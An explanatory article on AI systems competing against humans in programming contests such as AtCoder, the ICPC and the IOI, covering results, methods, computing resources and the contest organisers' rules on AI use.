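Scores on LiveCodeBench Pro have since risen a lot. In September 2026 Ficek and colleagues reported that the Chinese model GLM 5.2 solved 83.8% of the benchmark's problems with one attempt at each. That figure combines all difficulty levels, so it doesn't show how many hard problems the model solved. The benchmark also rates models on the Codeforces scale. As of May 2026, Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* page listed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2887, Gemini 3 Pro at 2439 and GPT-5 at 2176. GPT-5's rating is modest despite its 11 correct answers in Baku, which is another sign that results depend heavily on the system around a model.

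### Altman's forecast for 2025

In February 2025 Altman said that an internal OpenAI model ranked about 50th in the world at competitive programming, and that OpenAI might reach first place by the end of the year. Five school students beat OpenAI's system at the IOI that summer. No university team matched it at the ICPC in September, but the ICPC is only for students, so it doesn't test a system against all of the world's best programmers. Codeforces does rank them, but it had barred AI from its rated rounds in 2024, so OpenAI had no official way to take first place there.

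## Has an AI won a live contest, and what did winning show?

OpenAI's system outscored every student team at the ICPC in September 2025, but it competed in a separate track. Three months later, an AI agent came first in the regular standings of an online AtCoder contest, ahead of 804 people. In July 2026, an OpenAI system beat all the human finalists in both divisions of AtCoder's World Tour Finals.

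### A narrow defeat in July 2025

OpenAI's model had finished second in the heuristic final a year earlier. About a dozen finalists in Tokyo had ten hours for one optimisation problem and could submit a new version every five minutes. The model worked on its own under the same rules, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. It led for most of the contest, but Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho and used to work at OpenAI, overtook it near the end.

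Dębiak scored 1,812,272,558,909 points against the model's 1,654,675,725,406, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025). His score was 9.5% higher, but that margin is hard to interpret because each heuristic problem has its own scoring formula. Heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) describes the model as comparable to o3 and says everyone used identical hardware from AtCoder. That hardware presumably didn't include the data centre that ran the model. OpenAI sponsored the event, but its models were not yet good enough for the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

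### ALE-Agent's online win

The agent that won in December 2025 came from Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo. AtCoder had let Sakana AI enter ALE-Agent in its regular online heuristic contests. The agent came 154th in one contest and 21st in the next, in May 2025, each time against roughly 1,000 people, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*.

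ALE-Agent won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, a four-hour contest on 14 December. The problem involved machines that make apples, machines that make those machines, and so on. Contestants had to write a program that plans 500 steps of production by choosing which machines to upgrade and in what order. ALE-Agent submitted nothing for the first two hours. Its first submission put it first in the provisional standings, and after a close race with a contestant called yosupo, it took the lead for good about half an hour later, according to Sakana AI's *First AI Agent to Win a Competitive Optimization Programming Contest*.

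Each program ALE-Agent produced searched for a better production plan. To improve the programs, the agent had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro write many versions in parallel. It selected the best, summarised what had and hadn't worked, and used those lessons when asking for the next versions. It made 4,773 calls to the two models, about 20 a minute on average. The run cost about $1,300, including about $1,000 in model fees.

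The winning program built its first plan greedily, by taking whichever upgrade looked best at each step. It valued machines that were not yet running as if they were, which presumably stopped it from neglecting investments that pay off late. It then improved the plan by simulated annealing. This standard method makes a random change, keeps it if the score rises, and sometimes keeps it even if the score falls. In the usual version, the probability of keeping a change that lowers the score by Δ is:

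$$P(\text{keep}) = e^{-\Delta/T}$$

The number *T*, called the temperature, falls as the search goes on. A change that lowers the score by 10 points has a 37% chance of being accepted when *T* is 10, but only a 0.7% chance when *T* is 2. So the program can abandon a mediocre plan early in the search, and later it rarely accepts a change that lowers the score.

Small changes to a plan work badly on this problem. If a plan has invested everything in one line of machines, moving a single step to another line usually lowers the score. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees AtCoder's heuristic contests, said that ALE-Agent and yosupo both avoided this by changing large parts of the plan at once. He thought ALE-Agent's more varied ways of rebuilding a plan had given it the advantage. The organisers had expected programs to explore many rough plans first and then refine the promising ones.

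Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected language models to struggle with it because he thought a good greedy method required insight from experiments. He didn't find that insight in ALE-Agent's logs, and he still rated humans higher on that part of the problem. He attributed the agent's advantage to an overwhelming amount of trial and error combined with the models' reasoning.

Although ALE-Agent won a contest, Sakana AI calculated its overall rating as 2592, which would put it 66th among active users. AtCoder (2026) lists a rating of 3332 for nikaj, a finalist that year. In its 2025 tests, ALE-Agent did well in four-hour contests but struggled in two-week ones, where people have time to run careful experiments.

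### Both AtCoder finals in 2026

OpenAI sponsored the 2026 finals too, and AtCoder included OpenAI's agent as an exhibition entrant. AtCoder offered an extra 600,000 yen to anyone who came first and beat the AI. That condition implies that a person could win the title with a lower score than the AI.

The heuristic final lasted two days, with a break in submissions overnight. The organisers chose a problem meant to favour humans, but Dębiak told Understanding AI that OpenAI's system "completely demolished" the humans. He guessed that they would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

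The margin is clearer in the algorithm final, which took place the next day and lasted seven hours. Problems A and B were worth 900 points each, C was worth 1,500, and D and E were worth 2,500 each. OpenAI's system solved all five and scored the maximum of 8,300 points. None of the twelve humans solved C or E, and the best of them, tour1st, scored 4,300, the combined value of A, B and D.

The contest was closer than the final score suggests. OpenAI's system solved problems A, B and C quickly, but two hours in, it had made several failed attempts at D and E, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). It solved D after about three hours and E later. Without those two, it would have finished with 3,300 points, behind tour1st. Solving D raised its score to 5,800, more than any human reached.

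Borys Minaiev, an ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, had expected the system to solve everything, but not with so much difficulty. In tests on earlier AtCoder contests, it had typically finished within an hour. He said problems D and E were significantly harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. Dębiak thought the long time it took was itself a sign of progress, since AI systems used to find a solution quickly or not at all.

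Minaiev described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release, with a small amount of software that let it use more computing power. It had no internet access. He said his team could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier. The Decoder does not report how much computing power the system used.

### IOI 2026

The 2026 IOI took place in Tashkent in August, with 375 contestants (Zhong, 2026, *IOI 2026*). During the contest, NVIDIA's system scored 535.4 out of 600 points. Ficek and colleagues report that the best student scored 498.27 and that the cutoff for a gold medal was 361.12. The IOI did not supervise NVIDIA's run, so the result is weaker evidence than OpenAI's wins in Tokyo.

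For each task, the system wrote 200 programs, submitted ten and used their scores on the subtasks to guide the next 200. After four such rounds it wrote 1,000 more. It ran these on test inputs it had generated, then submitted the ten that looked best. In total, it wrote 1,800 programs per task and used all 50 permitted submissions.

The researchers stored the model's numbers less precisely so that it could make many more attempts in the time available. This made the model 3.7 times as fast, but lowered its score on the IOI 2025 problems, with one attempt per task, from 59.4% to 52.8%.

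After the contest, Ficek and colleagues ran a simpler version of the system five times on the same problems. It averaged 521.72 points, also above the best student, but its scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, and the lowest would have put it just behind that student.

The Decoder expected OpenAI to target the 2026 IOI next, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a result. The ICPC says its next World Finals will take place in Dubai from 4 to 9 April 2027. The Dubai Media Office says the event's sponsors include OpenAI and Google.

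### Equal time, unequal resources

These systems had the same amount of time as the humans but far more resources. NVIDIA used up to 760 graphics processors at once, which over two five-hour contest days comes to at most 7,600 processor-hours for six tasks. Ficek and colleagues concede that their system and the human contestants did not have equal resources.

Their own figures show how much the extra attempts matter. On the IOI 2025 problems, an earlier version of the same model averaged 304 points with one attempt per task, far below the gold line. With five rounds of attempts and feedback, it averaged 502, well above the line.

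Alarifi and Alam (2026), in *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, tested an AI with much less help. They gave GPT-5.5 three past IOI tasks, set its reasoning effort to medium and allowed one program per run, with no feedback. Across 81 runs per task, it averaged about 67, 31 and 25 points out of 100. It scored above the average contestant on one task and below the average gold medallist on all three. Here the comparison favours the students, who could revise their programs after seeing their scores. The researchers also chose tasks that give partial credit for better solutions, which may not be typical of the IOI.

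Contests rank entrants by what they solve within the time limit. The wins show that an AI system can beat the best people by that measure, but not that AI solves problems with less effort than people do.

Computing power alone cannot explain the wins. OpenAI presumably had plenty of it in July 2025, when it lost the heuristic final and could not compete in the algorithm final. Minaiev's remark about the previous six months suggests that better models made much of the difference, though nobody outside OpenAI can check this without knowing how much computing power each system used. Most companies could easily afford ALE-Agent's $1,300, though it is a large sum for an amateur.

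### Can an AI still enter an online contest?

AtCoder's organisers also worry about computing resources. In *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC*, they wrote that it was unfair if people did little and results were "driven primarily by computational resources". They had banned automated improvement for this reason, but by July 2026 the ban had become hard to apply. According to AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026), some ordinary AI services had begun to write code, test it and improve it by themselves when given a standard prompt.

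AtCoder then banned AI in short heuristic contests in August. It was also concerned that contestants could buy an advantage with more expensive AI plans. It still allows certain code-completion tools, because heuristic solutions are long and these tools don't spend time reasoning about the problem. For long contests it plans two divisions, one for humans only and one in which it expects contestants to use AI. It may eventually offer an official AI service with a fixed credit limit, so that everyone would get the same amount of help.

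AtCoder had closed its algorithm contests to AI earlier. When it tightened its rules in November 2024, it exempted the Grand Contest, its hardest regular series, because it planned to give that series only problems AI could not solve (*Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC Due to Technological Advancement*, 2024). It also exempted the top division of its next-hardest series until AI could solve many of the easier problems (*Generative AI Rule Changes Regarding ARC Div. 1*). In October 2025, AtCoder extended the ban to the Grand Contest (*Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC Due to Technological Advancement*, 2025).

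AtCoder's current rules for algorithm contests (AtCoder, 2025) allow AI only for translating problem statements, with a prompt that AtCoder specifies. The rules also apply to unrated participants, so an AI can't compete unrated either. Contestants may still use code that an AI wrote before the contest began.

The Codeforces ban also covers asking an AI to fix a program that the judge has rejected. MikeMirzayanov explains that the site catches cheats by looking for contestants whose programs match. One user objected that an AI can write a different program each time. A reply, evidently from the site's staff, admitted that Codeforces could not strictly enforce every rule in online contests. So an AI could secretly win a round, but only by cheating. To win openly on either site under these rules, it would need the kind of special permission ALE-Agent had.

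### Contests and practical programming

OpenAI chose this goal in 2016 because a program that writes other programs would be "very powerful". The heuristic contests are the closest of these to practical work, since AtCoder often bases them on problems such as delivery routes and factory schedules. Nochide, who works for an optimisation company, called ALE-Agent a formidable rival but expected the technology to be "a tremendous weapon for humanity". A company with a similar planning problem might well pay $1,300 to get a better solution the same day.

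Contest organisers do part of a programmer's job by describing the problem precisely, deciding what counts as a good answer and providing a way to measure it. At work, programmers often have to find out what people need, then change a large existing program without breaking it. Other people may have to maintain the result for years, while a contest program only has to work until the judging ends. Contest wins are therefore little evidence of these skills. Understanding AI reported OpenAI's two wins in Tokyo under a subheading that said human programmers were not obsolete, "at least not yet". Ficek and colleagues also warn that their findings may not apply beyond competitive programming.

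Even so, AtCoder expects people to write large amounts of code without AI less and less often. This is one reason it doesn't want to keep tightening its rules each time the models improve.
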